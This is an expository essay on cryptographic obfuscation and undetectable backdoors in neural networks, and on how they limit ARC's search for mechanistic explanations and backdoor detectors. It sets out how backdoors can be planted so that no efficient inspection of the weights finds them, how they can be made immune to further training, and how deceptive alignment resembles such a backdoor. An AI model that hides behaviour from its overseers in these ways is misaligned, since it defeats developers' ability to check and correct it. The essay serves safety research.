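# Obfuscated programs and planted backdoors as obstacles to explaining neural networks

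## The question and the ideas it needs

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights in small steps until the program does well on examples, so nobody writes down the method the finished network uses to turn inputs into outputs. Its developers can run it and observe its outputs, but they usually cannot explain them. Paul Christiano, who returned in 2026 to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives an example in *returning to arc* (2026). He can test GPT-5.6, an OpenAI language model, on randomly generated mathematics problems and find that it solves them at a high rate, but he cannot predict that rate by analysing how the model works.

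ARC, a theory group, wants to make such predictions possible. It is looking for an algorithm that explains a trained network well enough to predict its behaviour over a whole range of inputs, including those too rare to appear in any test. Its motive is safety, because a powerful AI system might act catastrophically on so small a fraction of its inputs that a developer who tests it on random ones will almost certainly see nothing wrong. ARC hopes to compute the probability of catastrophe from the network's structure, then train the network until that probability is acceptably small.

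Two results from cryptography seem to be obstacles to explaining neural networks. The first is indistinguishability obfuscation, which most cryptographers believe is possible. It scrambles a program so that efficient observers learn nothing from its code beyond what the program does. The second is a way to plant hidden backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) shows how a malicious trainer can hide a behaviour in certain kinds of model so that no efficient inspection finds it, even with full access to the weights and the training data. If some networks resist every efficient attempt to interpret them, no efficient algorithm can explain every network from its weights alone. How serious this is for ARC depends on what counts as an explanation and on what the explainer gets to see besides the finished weights.

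### What ARC means by an explanation

In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation is a string in some formal language that describes the structure of a network. An algorithm called the estimator takes in the network's weights and the explanation, which ARC writes as π and also calls advice, and returns a number such as the network's average output over some distribution of inputs. Unlike an explanation in the ordinary sense, π need not be something a person can understand, and it may be as long as the network's list of weights and just as opaque.

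Most research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, aims for explanations that people can read and accepts that they will be partial. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the long-standing aim of Anthropic's team as a full understanding of a network's mechanisms, through interpretable components and the ways they interact. The team has since shifted much of its effort to work that should help AI safety within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. ARC still aims for a complete explanation but does not require that people be able to read it.

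It is unclear whether this makes the task easier. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), argues that finding any explanation at all is probably much easier than finding one that people can follow. But ARC also wants to explain the whole mechanism by which a network achieves its low error on the training data, which makes the task harder. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* concedes that such an explanation probably cannot conveniently assume, for example, that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. An account that satisfies an interpretability researcher might also fail as a formal argument.

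The idea of an explanation that falls short of proof comes from mathematics. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from how number theorists estimate quantities they can prove very little about. One example is the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Someone who knows of no connection between "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" can multiply the two probabilities and expect about N/(ln N)² twin primes below N. This estimate relies on the presumption of independence, which means treating two quantities as unrelated until somebody points out a relation.

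Such an estimate can be revised. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime, and the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30 per cent. Without corrections, the same reasoning predicts just as many prime pairs of the form x and x + 1, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair, since one of any two neighbouring numbers is even.

A proof checker either accepts a proof or disproof of a statement or gives no verdict. Christiano and colleagues want a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, that always returns a best guess and revises it as it receives arguments. ARC's explanations are the arguments the estimator takes as input. The researchers do not expect every valid argument to make the guess more accurate, because an argument may reveal one relation but not another that would cancel it out.

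This kind of reasoning applies to programs as well as to primes. SHA-256 is a standard scrambling function that outputs 256 bits. Without running it, we can estimate the probability that some 256-bit input makes it output all zeros. If we treat the inputs to each internal operation as independent, each output bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a given input produces all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible inputs. If we treat their outputs as independent too, the probability that at least one produces all zeros is about 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent.

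### Estimates from structure and estimates from samples

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic when it is deduced from the structure of a computation. The usual alternative is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and assuming the results are typical.

*Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference with a catastrophe detector, a second program that labels each output of a network as catastrophic or harmless. Suppose analysis of the detector shows that it raises the alarm only when three conditions hold at once, and analysis of the network shows that these conditions arise independently, each on one input in a million. The probability of an alarm is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling alone would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs. Knowing the structure reduces the number to about three million, a million for each condition, and understanding the conditions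 themselves could reduce it further.

This calculation assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the probability of an alarm would be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher, but measuring each condition separately would give the same results. An explanation therefore has to get the relations between a network's parts right, and it might miss a relation that somebody has hidden cryptographically.

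In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses a working definition of "mechanistic" that forbids assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to the parts of a network as well as the whole, and its consequences can look perverse. For example, a crude analysis might suggest that a network with n-bit inputs has an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs that the estimator tries. A statistician would conclude that the average is close to 1, but a mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, because it has checked only a hundred of the 2ⁿ inputs and has no structural reason to think that the others behave the same way. It may return 1 only if it is given an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

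ARC insists on a mechanistic analysis of the model itself because training has optimised the weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them. Nothing has optimised the outside world in that way, so ARC accepts using samples to learn which inputs the model will receive. An estimator may also pick at random which inputs to examine, provided that it does not extrapolate from them.

ARC says it has no formal definition of "mechanistic", which leaves its main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, somewhat vague. The conjecture is that, given a suitable explanation, a mechanistic estimate can be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes a method that achieves this in a simple setting. It estimates the average output of a wide network with random weights more accurately than sampling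 does, without running the network. However, a network with random weights has learned nothing, and Hilton expects trained networks to be much more difficult.

### Circuits, efficiency and the worst case

The cryptographic results concern circuits, which are fixed networks of logic gates that take a string of n bits and compute an output, usually a single bit in what follows. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* notes that circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks, and that one can read a model's output one bit at a time. A proof that some circuits resist analysis therefore also applies to networks that someone could build by choosing the weights. It does not establish whether ordinary training ever produces such weights.

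An algorithm is efficient here if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Trying every input of a circuit with n input bits takes 2ⁿ runs, or about 10³⁰ for n = 100. An observer with unlimited time could tabulate the circuit's output on every input, so cryptographic obstacles only affect observers with limited computation.

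Computational indistinguishability makes this precise. Suppose two procedures each produce circuits at random, and a test receives one circuit and guesses which procedure produced it. The outputs of the two procedures are computationally indistinguishable if every polynomial-time test does only negligibly better than a coin toss, meaning that its advantage shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other inverse power of n as n grows. The circuits may still differ in ways that a test with unlimited computing time would easily detect. Proofs of indistinguishability usually assume that some particular computational problem is infeasible, and they are only as strong as that assumption.

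A worst-case guarantee holds for every circuit, including one that an adversary designed to defeat the method, while an average-case guarantee holds for typical circuits from a stated distribution. A cryptographer can rule out a worst-case guarantee with one family of bad circuits, however contrived, so a method without that guarantee could still work on nearly every network that people train. ARC still takes the worst case seriously because it cannot predict which structures training will produce, and any limit it places on an imagined adversary may turn out to be unrealistic.

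### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is a change to a model that alters its output on a secret input, called the trigger, and on almost no others. Ordinary testing will not reveal the backdoor, because a tester who does not know the trigger has practically no chance of trying it.

Static detection means deciding from the model alone whether it contains a backdoor. In runtime detection, which ARC also calls dynamic detection, the detector receives the model and one input, and has to decide whether that input triggers a backdoor. A runtime detector does not have to search for the trigger, because an attacker has to submit the trigger to use the backdoor. But the detector has to run alongside the model for as long as the model is in use.

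Because the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues defeat static detection, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, instead study runtime detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. They point out that runtime detection is enough when the attacker has only one opportunity to tamper with the model.

ARC is interested in backdoors more because of deceptive alignment than because of saboteurs. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a model behaves well in training because it reasons that it is in training, and behaves badly when signs of training are absent. Such a model resembles one with a backdoor triggered by a clue that training is over, except that ordinary training produced it rather than an attacker.

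### Whether an explanation exists and whether anyone can find it

An explanation of a network may exist and yet be infeasible to find from the weights. In ARC's work on backdoors, for example, an attacker uses a secret key to build an altered circuit. Anyone who holds the key can easily tell this circuit from the original, but a defender who has only the circuit and the input does hardly better than chance. Although the key is a short string, no efficient procedure recovers it from what the defender can see.

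Christiano is more confident that explanations exist than that they can be found. In *returning to arc* he describes ARC's plan as resting on two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have in essentially every case made sense of results that at first surprised them. The second is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have discovered and explained thousands of phenomena by hand, so an automatic search might likewise be able to explain a behaviour that an automatic search discovered. He thinks the chance that this second bet holds is less than even. ARC's earlier post had already identified the search for explanations as the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk. If that search fails, the existence of good explanations is of little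 practical use.

Hardness results like those in cryptography are relevant to the second bet, and they apply to an explainer who starts from the finished product. Someone who built a circuit, or watched each step of its construction, may have information that nobody can efficiently extract from the result. ARC wants its explainer to have this kind of information, by searching for the explanation during training and recording each piece of structure as it enters the weights.

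## How program obfuscation works and what it hides

Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it gives the same outputs but its code no longer shows how it produces them. Software companies have long done this informally by shuffling the logic of games and other products, but people regularly undo it. Cryptographers want a version with a mathematical guarantee, and much of the early work went into finding one that was strong enough to be useful but not so strong that it was impossible to achieve.

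### The black-box ideal and why it fails

The strongest natural guarantee is that the obfuscated code is no more useful than a sealed box that accepts inputs and returns outputs. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, a paper first presented in 2001, made this precise and then proved it impossible in general. Let O(C) be the obfuscated version of a circuit C. Their definition requires that for every efficient algorithm A that reads O(C) and outputs one bit, there is an efficient simulator S that can only query C, and that outputs 1 with almost the same probability:

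|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount.

A is restricted to one bit of output because otherwise it could output O(C) itself, which is a working program for the function. For many functions, nobody can produce such a program from queries alone, so the ideal would fail trivially. Barak and colleagues showed that it fails even when A outputs only one bit.

Their proof starts with two programs that share two random secret strings, α and β, each k bits long. Program C returns β on the input α, and k zeros on every other input. Program D takes a program as input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise. Anyone who has code for both, however scrambled, can run D on C and get 1.

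Someone who can only query the two programs cannot tell C from a program Z that returns zeros on every input. Each guess at α has a 2⁻ᵏ chance of being right, and to get a 1 from D they would have to write a program that turns α into β without knowing either string. Someone who has the code can tell them apart, because D returns 1 when given C and 0 when given Z (unless β happens to be all zeros). The code, in any form, therefore reveals one bit that black-box access does not.

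Barak and colleagues combined C and D into a single unobfuscatable program by adding a selector bit, where 0 runs C and 1 runs D. The attacker splits the obfuscated program into its two halves and gives the C half to the D half as input.

A circuit has a fixed input length, and the obfuscated C may be too large to fit into D. The proof for circuits therefore replaces D with a circuit that contains a hidden encryption key. This circuit supplies encryptions of the bits of α. Given two encrypted bits and a logic operation, it returns an encryption of the result. Given encrypted bits that decrypt to β, it returns α. An attacker who can see the gates of C can use this circuit to run C on the encrypted α, one gate at a time, and then submit the result, an encryption of β, to get α. Someone who can only query C cannot do this, because they cannot see its gates.

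This encryption requires a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. If an efficient black-box obfuscator existed, it could be used to build a one-way function, so the proof that such obfuscators are impossible doesn't rely on any unproved assumption.

If one-way functions exist, a stronger version of the construction produces circuits whose entire original code an attacker can recover from any equivalent circuit. Obfuscation still fails if the obfuscator has unlimited time or if the obfuscated circuit is allowed to make occasional random errors. Under standard assumptions such as the hardness of factoring, the result holds even for constant-depth threshold circuits, whose gates compare a sum of their inputs with a threshold, much as the units of a simple neural network do.

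This result is only mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to explain programs. It shows that the code of some programs reveals more than their behaviour does, however the code is scrambled. But Barak and colleagues call their counterexample somewhat contrived, and stress that programs might still be unintelligible in some weaker but precise sense.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

They proposed such a weaker sense in the same work. An indistinguishability obfuscator, written iO, is an efficient randomised algorithm that takes in a circuit and returns another. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, define it by two conditions:

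- For every circuit C and every input x, the obfuscated circuit returns exactly C(x).
- If C₀ and C₁ have the same size and the same input and output lengths, and C₀(x) = C₁(x) for every x, then no efficient test can tell iO(C₀) from iO(C₁) with more than negligible advantage.

Both requirements on the pair are necessary. If the circuits differed on some input, a tester who knew that input could run the obfuscated circuit on it and see which of the two had been obfuscated. If they differed in size, the length of the obfuscated circuit could reveal the same thing. Sizes are easy to match by padding the smaller circuit with gates that do nothing. For example, "x and (y or z)" takes two gates and the equivalent "(x and y) or (x and z)" takes three, so adding one idle gate to the first makes them a valid pair.

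The obfuscator's randomness also matters because the tester may know both original circuits. If the obfuscator were deterministic, the tester could run it on each of them and compare the results with the circuit in hand. A deterministic obfuscator could prevent this only by turning all equivalent circuits of a given size into the same circuit. With unlimited time, it could easily do so by going through all circuits in order of size and outputting the first that computes the right function. Achieving something comparable in polynomial time is hard.

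The definition only compares two obfuscated circuits, but it implies that obfuscation can hide secrets. Suppose a developer obfuscates a circuit C, and some equivalent circuit C′ of the same size reveals no secret. No efficient observer can tell iO(C) from iO(C′). Anything an observer can learn from iO(C′) they could also learn from C′, by running the obfuscator on it. So iO(C) reveals no more than C′ does.

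The same reasoning applies to every equivalent circuit of that size, including the least revealing one, even if nobody knows how to write it. Cryptographers therefore call iO "best possible" obfuscation. If any method can hide a given fact about a circuit, iO hides it too, provided that the developer first pads the circuit to the size that the other method would produce. iO hides nothing about the circuits of Barak and colleagues, because every equivalent circuit reveals the source code.

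An efficient interpreter therefore also cannot recover a program's original design from its obfuscated code. If a clearly organised circuit and a muddled one have the same size and compute the same function, the interpreter cannot tell their obfuscated versions apart, so it cannot use whatever made the first circuit easy to explain.

### What the known constructions rest on

For almost twenty years nobody knew how to build iO from assumptions that cryptographers already trusted. Researchers proposed dozens of candidates, but each relied on a hardness assumption invented for the purpose, and other researchers broke several of those assumptions. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the cryptographers behind the undetectable backdoors, told Quanta Magazine (2020) that fewer people believed in iO as the years passed.

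Jain and colleagues changed this in August 2020 with a construction that needs four assumptions, all of which other cryptographers had introduced for other purposes:

- **Learning with errors (LWE).** Take a secret list of numbers s and a random public table A, compute s·A modulo a prime, and add a small error to every entry. The result looks random to any efficient observer. Without the errors, school algebra would recover s.
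- **Learning parity with noise (LPN), over a large field.** The set-up is the same, but most entries have no error at all and the few errors can be of any size.
- **A very simple pseudorandom generator.** A function stretches n random bits into n^(1+τ) bits that look random, for some constant τ above zero, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.
- **SXDH.** This assumption concerns two algebraic groups linked by a special map. In either group, someone who sees gˣ and gʸ cannot tell gˣʸ from a random element.

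Earlier work had reduced iO to LWE, SXDH, the simple generator and one missing part, a second generator whose seed is partly public and whose output is a quadratic function of the private part of the seed. Jain and colleagues built this second generator from LPN. They publish the simple generator's seed masked with LPN noise. The errors this adds are rare, so a short correction stored in the private part can repair the outputs they spoil.

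All four assumptions have to hold even against an attacker who runs for time 2^(λ^c), for some constant c above zero. Here λ is the security parameter, which sets how hard the scheme is to break and is typically 100 or 120.

The construction runs in polynomial time, but the polynomial is enormous. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, estimates in *Obfuscation* (2026) that schemes of this kind take more than λ¹⁰ steps, which is over 10²⁰ for λ = 100. A newer lattice-based design called Diamond iO needs far less computation, but Buterin's assessment in *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) is that it is still infeasible to run, and it relies on much less tested assumptions. A third approach repeatedly rewrites small pieces of a reversible circuit, but its security has not been reduced to a well-studied problem (Buterin, *Obfuscation (Part III)*, 2026).

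Obfuscation takes so much computation that nobody is going to obfuscate a large neural network, and obfuscated circuits probably don't arise by accident. A worst-case guarantee must still cover them, because the obfuscator is slow but runs in polynomial time.

Quantum computers are a more serious threat to the construction, because a large one could compute discrete logarithms and so break SXDH. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) say the main pressing question in the area is whether there is iO that survives quantum attack. They note that all the lattice-based candidates use new, non-standard assumptions, many of which have already been broken. They also show that, assuming LWE, a way to obfuscate pseudorandom functions would be enough to obfuscate general circuits.

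New candidates continue to appear. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists several, including one from 2025 that combines NTRU, an older lattice problem, with a new variant of LWE. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) shows a limit on how cryptographers can justify quantum obfuscation, though it does not attack any scheme. The limit applies to black-box reductions, which are proofs that turn any successful attacker on a scheme into an attacker on the underlying assumption. The paper constructs an attacker with unlimited computing power and an efficient imitation that no efficient algorithm can tell apart from it. A reduction that works with the unlimited attacker must also work with the imitation, and would then break the assumption efficiently. So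 either no such reduction exists or the assumption is false.

AI systems have recently found attacks on lattice problems, which could affect iO. In November 2026 Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems, including some versions of LWE, in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly slower than polynomial. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), reports that Anthropic found no better classical attack on mainstream lattice cryptosystems and no better quantum attack on unstructured ones. Other results in the same collection strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. Jain and colleagues use plain, unstructured LWE, so these findings do not weaken their construction. The 2025 candidate is more exposed because NTRU has algebraic structure,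 although CIRG does not discuss it.

CIRG also mentions classical attacks on structured lattices that are only slightly faster than exponential. They build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem with n variables takes time exponential in n. An attack that takes 2^(n/log n) steps, for instance, would be compatible with the assumptions of Jain and colleagues, which require only that attacks running in time 2^(n^c) fail for some c > 0, however small.

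### Puncturable pseudorandom functions

Obfuscation becomes much more powerful when combined with a puncturable pseudorandom function. An ordinary pseudorandom function has a secret key K, and no efficient observer without K can tell its values from random ones. Puncturing the key at a point x* produces a reduced key that computes the function everywhere except at x*. The function's value at x* still looks random to someone who holds the reduced key.

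The standard construction is a binary tree. It uses a pseudorandom generator that turns a seed into a string twice as long, whose halves become the left and right seeds. The key K is the seed at the root. Applying the generator to K gives the seeds for nodes 0 and 1, applying it to the seed of node 0 gives the seeds for 00 and 01, and so on. With 3-bit inputs there are eight leaves, and the function's value at 010 is the string reached by going left, right, then left from the root.

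To puncture the key at 010, the owner withholds every seed on the path to that leaf, namely the root and the nodes 0, 01 and 010. They hand over the seeds of the nodes that branch off the path:

| Seed handed over | Inputs whose values it gives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 101, 110, 111 |
| 00 | 000, 001 |
| 011 | 011 |

These three seeds give all seven other values. The value at 010 stays hidden because the two halves of the generator's output look like independent random strings, so the seed of node 1 reveals nothing useful about the seed of node 0. Likewise, the seed of node 00 reveals nothing useful about the seed of node 01, and the value at 011 reveals nothing useful about the value at 010.

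For n-bit inputs, the punctured key consists of n seeds, so with 128-bit inputs, 128 seeds cover all but one of the 2¹²⁸ values. The key reveals where the puncture is, because the positions of the seeds show which path is missing. The tree needs only a pseudorandom generator, which cryptographers can build from any one-way function.

### Puncture, hard-code, obfuscate

In 2014 Amit Sahai and Brent Waters described a general way of combining the two tools, which Christiano and colleagues use against defenders in their backdoor detection game. The aim is to change what an obfuscated program does at one point without any efficient observer noticing. Write F_K for the pseudorandom function with key K, and compare three programs, all padded to the same size:

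1. The original program contains K and returns F_K(x) on every input x.
2. The punctured program contains the key punctured at x*, together with the correct value F_K(x*) written into its code as a constant. It returns the constant on x* and uses the punctured key everywhere else.
3. The altered program is the same as the punctured one, except that the constant is a random string.

The original and the punctured program compute the same function, so the definition of iO guarantees that their obfuscated versions look alike.

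The punctured and the altered program compute different functions, so iO alone does not guarantee that their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable. That guarantee comes from the security of the punctured pseudorandom function. If an efficient test could tell the obfuscated versions apart, someone who holds the punctured key and a string z could write z into the program, obfuscate it and run the test. The result would help them tell whether z is the true value at x* or a random string, which would contradict that security. The argument requires the obfuscator to be efficient, since the attacker has to run it.

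Together, the two steps show that no efficient test can tell the obfuscated original from the obfuscated altered program, even if the tester knows x*. The tester can run the program at x* but cannot know what it should return. Cryptographers call this step-by-step proof a hybrid argument. It can have any polynomial number of steps, because the negligible advantages a test might gain at each step still add up to a negligible total.

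In the 1970s Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman suggested turning a secret-key cipher into a public-key one by publishing an obfuscated version of its encryption program. Barak and colleagues showed that this can't work for every cipher, by constructing ciphers for which any encryption program reveals the key. Sahai and Waters made it work for a cipher designed for the purpose. Their public program takes a message bit m and a random string r, uses a generator to stretch r into a string t twice as long, and outputs t along with m masked by F_K(t). The owner of the secret key K recomputes F_K(t) and removes the mask.

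The security proof replaces t in one encrypted message with a truly random string of the same length. An eavesdropper cannot detect the change, because the generator's outputs look random. But the generator can produce only a tiny fraction of the strings of that length, so the public program almost certainly never computes F_K at the new t. Puncturing K at this t therefore does not change the program's outputs, and iO guarantees that the eavesdropper cannot detect the puncturing either. F_K(t) now looks random to the eavesdropper, so it hides m.

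### What obfuscation leaves visible

An obfuscated circuit still works, so anyone who has it can run it. If its inputs are 20 bits long, about a million runs reveal its complete behaviour. With longer inputs, sampling can still measure anything that happens often. For example, a few thousand random inputs are enough to estimate how often the circuit outputs 1 to within a couple of percentage points. Obfuscation can hinder only methods that need to see how the circuit computes its outputs.

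Some functions can be learned completely just by running the program. Suppose a circuit with n input bits outputs 1 exactly when an odd number of certain chosen bits are 1. Someone who submits n inputs, each with a different single bit set to 1, learns which bits count and can write a clean version of the program. Barak and colleagues point out that functions anyone can learn exactly from queries are trivially obfuscatable, even in the black-box sense, because nobody can learn more about them from the code than from queries.

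Obfuscation also hides nothing from the person who carried it out. They have the original circuit and can keep the random bits that the obfuscator used. If they give both to someone else, that person can rerun the obfuscator and check that the result matches the obfuscated circuit bit for bit. A match confirms that the obfuscated circuit computes the same function as the original. An observer who recorded the obfuscator as it ran could confirm this too.

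## Backdoors that cannot be found by inspecting the model

The backdoors in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* take little computation to plant and need no obfuscator. The paper considers what a dishonest company could do if hired to train a model. In its main example, a bank orders a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on past applications that it didn't give the company. But the company may have planted a backdoor that guarantees approval for any application after a tiny change, such as one to the last digits of the requested amount. The company could then sell that change to applicants.

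Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give two main constructions for backdoors. The first uses digital signatures and works in every model, but the backdoor is hidden only from a client who can run the model but can't read its weights. The second, which uses doctored random numbers, works only in a narrow family of networks, where the backdoor stays hidden even from a client who reads every weight.

### What the attacker has to achieve

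The attacker needs two algorithms. One trains a model and outputs a secret key. The other takes any input x and the key, and returns a nearby input x′ that the model classifies the opposite way. Every input therefore has a triggering version close to it. These triggering versions must make up a negligible share of the inputs the model normally receives, or the client would notice the loss of accuracy.

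Undetectability is always defined relative to an honest training procedure, and it requires the attacker's models to be computationally indistinguishable from honestly trained ones. In the black-box version of this definition, the tester may only submit inputs and read outputs, while the white-box version gives the tester the model's full description, including its weights.

### A backdoor built from digital signatures

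A digital signature scheme has a private signing key and a public verification key. The owner of the signing key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the verification key can check it. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures on many others. Cryptographers can build such schemes from any one-way function.

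The attacker starts from any finished model h and divides its input bits into a main part w, a single bit y and a block σ long enough to hold a signature. The backdoored model checks whether σ is a valid signature of w and y together. If it is, the model outputs the class that y stands for. Otherwise it outputs whatever h outputs. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker sets y to the class they want, signs w and y, and writes the signature into σ. If signatures are n bits long, this changes at most n + 1 bits of the input.

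The two models can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who found a difference would have forged a signature. The proof therefore needs only the existence of one-way functions. It holds for every model, and the attacker does not need the training data. Other people cannot copy the attack, because each triggering input is a signed message and seeing many of them does not help anyone sign a new one.

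Reading the weights does not help anyone find a triggering input either, because signature schemes are designed to be secure against people who know the verification key. But it may well reveal that there is a backdoor, since Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check in their general construction. They also describe a lattice-based version that fits into four layers and looks more like a trained network, but they cannot prove that it is undetectable. Someone who recognised the check could state exactly which inputs trigger the backdoor, even without being able to produce one, and could cut it out of the network, so this backdoor is not much of an obstacle to explaining the model.

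Obfuscating the backdoored model would not obviously fix this weakness, because iO guarantees nothing about two models that compute different functions.

Further training may not remove the backdoor. The signature check always fails on ordinary inputs, and slightly changing its weights does not alter the model's output, so gradient descent, the usual training method, does not adjust them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also show how to make any network immune to gradient descent. The attacker combines three copies of the network by majority vote. A small change to any single weight affects at most one copy and leaves the vote unchanged, so the gradient is exactly zero for every weight.

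### A backdoor hidden in the random numbers

The white-box result concerns a training method called random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. It produces a network with one hidden layer. Hidden unit i computes

cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)),

where gᵢ is a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, gᵢ·x is the sum of the inputs weighted by those numbers, and bᵢ is a random shift. Training leaves gᵢ and bᵢ alone. It adjusts only the output weights, which combine the units into one sum, and the sign of that sum is the predicted class.

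The attacker runs this method as specified on the client's own data, except that they draw the gᵢ from a doctored distribution. They pick a secret vector s and choose each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is very close to a whole number plus one half, such as 1.5 or 3.5. To trigger the backdoor on an input x, they submit x + s.

Suppose gᵢ·x + bᵢ is 0.1 for some unit. The unit outputs the cosine of a tenth of a full turn (36 degrees), which is about 0.81. If gᵢ·s is 3.5, the triggering input raises the angle to 3.6 turns, which is equivalent to 216 degrees and has a cosine of about −0.81. Every other unit changes sign in the same way, so the weighted sum of the units changes sign too, whatever output weights training produced. The values of gᵢ·s are not exactly halfway between whole numbers, so the theorem assumes that the weighted sum is never extremely close to zero on the inputs concerned.

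The doctored vectors lie in thin parallel layers along the direction of s, so cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". They look normal in every direction at right angles to s. Detecting the layers without knowing s amounts to solving a version of learning with errors over the real numbers. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang showed in 2021 that this is as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices. The backdoor depends on the assumption that efficient quantum algorithms cannot solve such lattice problems. Anthropic's quantum algorithm for structured lattices does not refute this assumption, which concerns arbitrary lattices.

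The proof of undetectability is by contradiction. If an efficient test could tell backdoored networks from clean ones, someone could also use it to tell doctored vectors from normal ones, by using the vectors as the gᵢ, running the ordinary training method, and testing the resulting network. This contradicts the assumption that no efficient test can tell the two kinds of vectors apart. The argument still holds if the tester sees the training data, because the attacker did not alter it.

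The trigger can be small. In a model with d inputs, the secret s can be zero in all but d^(1/c) places, for any constant c. With a million inputs and c = 3, the attacker changes 100 of them. However, a smaller trigger is less secure, because the lattice problem that protects s has fewer dimensions, about 100 in this example.

Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. Anyone who sees an input and its triggering version can subtract one from the other to get s, and then use s on any input. But the attacker tampers only with the random number generator, so a client could demand a cryptographic proof that the company ran the right algorithm on the right data and still receive a backdoored network. The proof would also have to cover the randomness, which the client could supply or several servers could generate jointly. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues point out that such a proof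 helps only a client who is buying computing power, because a client who relies on the company's expertise has no prescribed algorithm to check.

They sketch a similar backdoor for networks whose hidden units are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The random weights vary slightly more along a secret direction than along others. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input raises the average output of the units above a threshold. This can change a negative classification into a positive one, but not the reverse. The backdoor is undetectable if the planted clique conjecture is true, which holds that no efficient algorithm can detect a moderately large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

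Both white-box constructions need a single hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that this makes the tester's task well defined, because the clean weights come from a known distribution. Most networks in use, however, have many layers, and training changes all of them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether the backdoor could survive further training.

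### What no test of the weights can certify

A certifier is an efficient algorithm that reads a network's weights and is meant to approve only networks without backdoors. A safe certifier approves networks with the random-features backdoor with at most negligible probability. Since no efficient algorithm can distinguish these networks from clean ones trained by the same method, a safe certifier must also approve the clean ones with at most negligible probability, which makes it useless for this whole family of networks.

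The same argument applies to explanations. An algorithm could compute an explanation π from the weights, pass it to ARC's estimator, and approve the network if the estimated risk is low. If every step is efficient, the whole procedure is an efficient test of the weights, so it fails to detect the backdoor, as other efficient tests do. Using a different explanation language or a better estimator does not help if the procedure remains efficient.

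Yet the backdoor has a good explanation, the vector s. Anyone who has s can compute gᵢ·s for every hidden unit, see that each value is close to a whole number plus one half, and conclude that adding s reverses the classification. The vector contains no more numbers than a single input, so it would easily fit into π. The theorem only rules out finding s efficiently from the weights.

An adversarial input is an ordinary input changed slightly to make the model misclassify it. If an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in a training method that always produces classifiers with no adversarial inputs, no efficient test can tell a perfectly robust classifier from one in which every input has an adversarial version nearby. The signature backdoor makes this true of any such method when the tester can only query the model. Extending the result to a tester who reads the weights would require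 a white-box backdoor in a robust training method, and random Fourier features do not provide one.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn's observation that an attacker who doesn't know the key s can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs for the random-features network than the ones s provides. The key therefore gives its owner no real advantage over other attackers. The construction still hides the tampering, so the argument about certifying that a model has no backdoor is unaffected. But the clean networks were never robust, so it is correct for a certifier not to certify them as robust.

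### Deeper networks and language models

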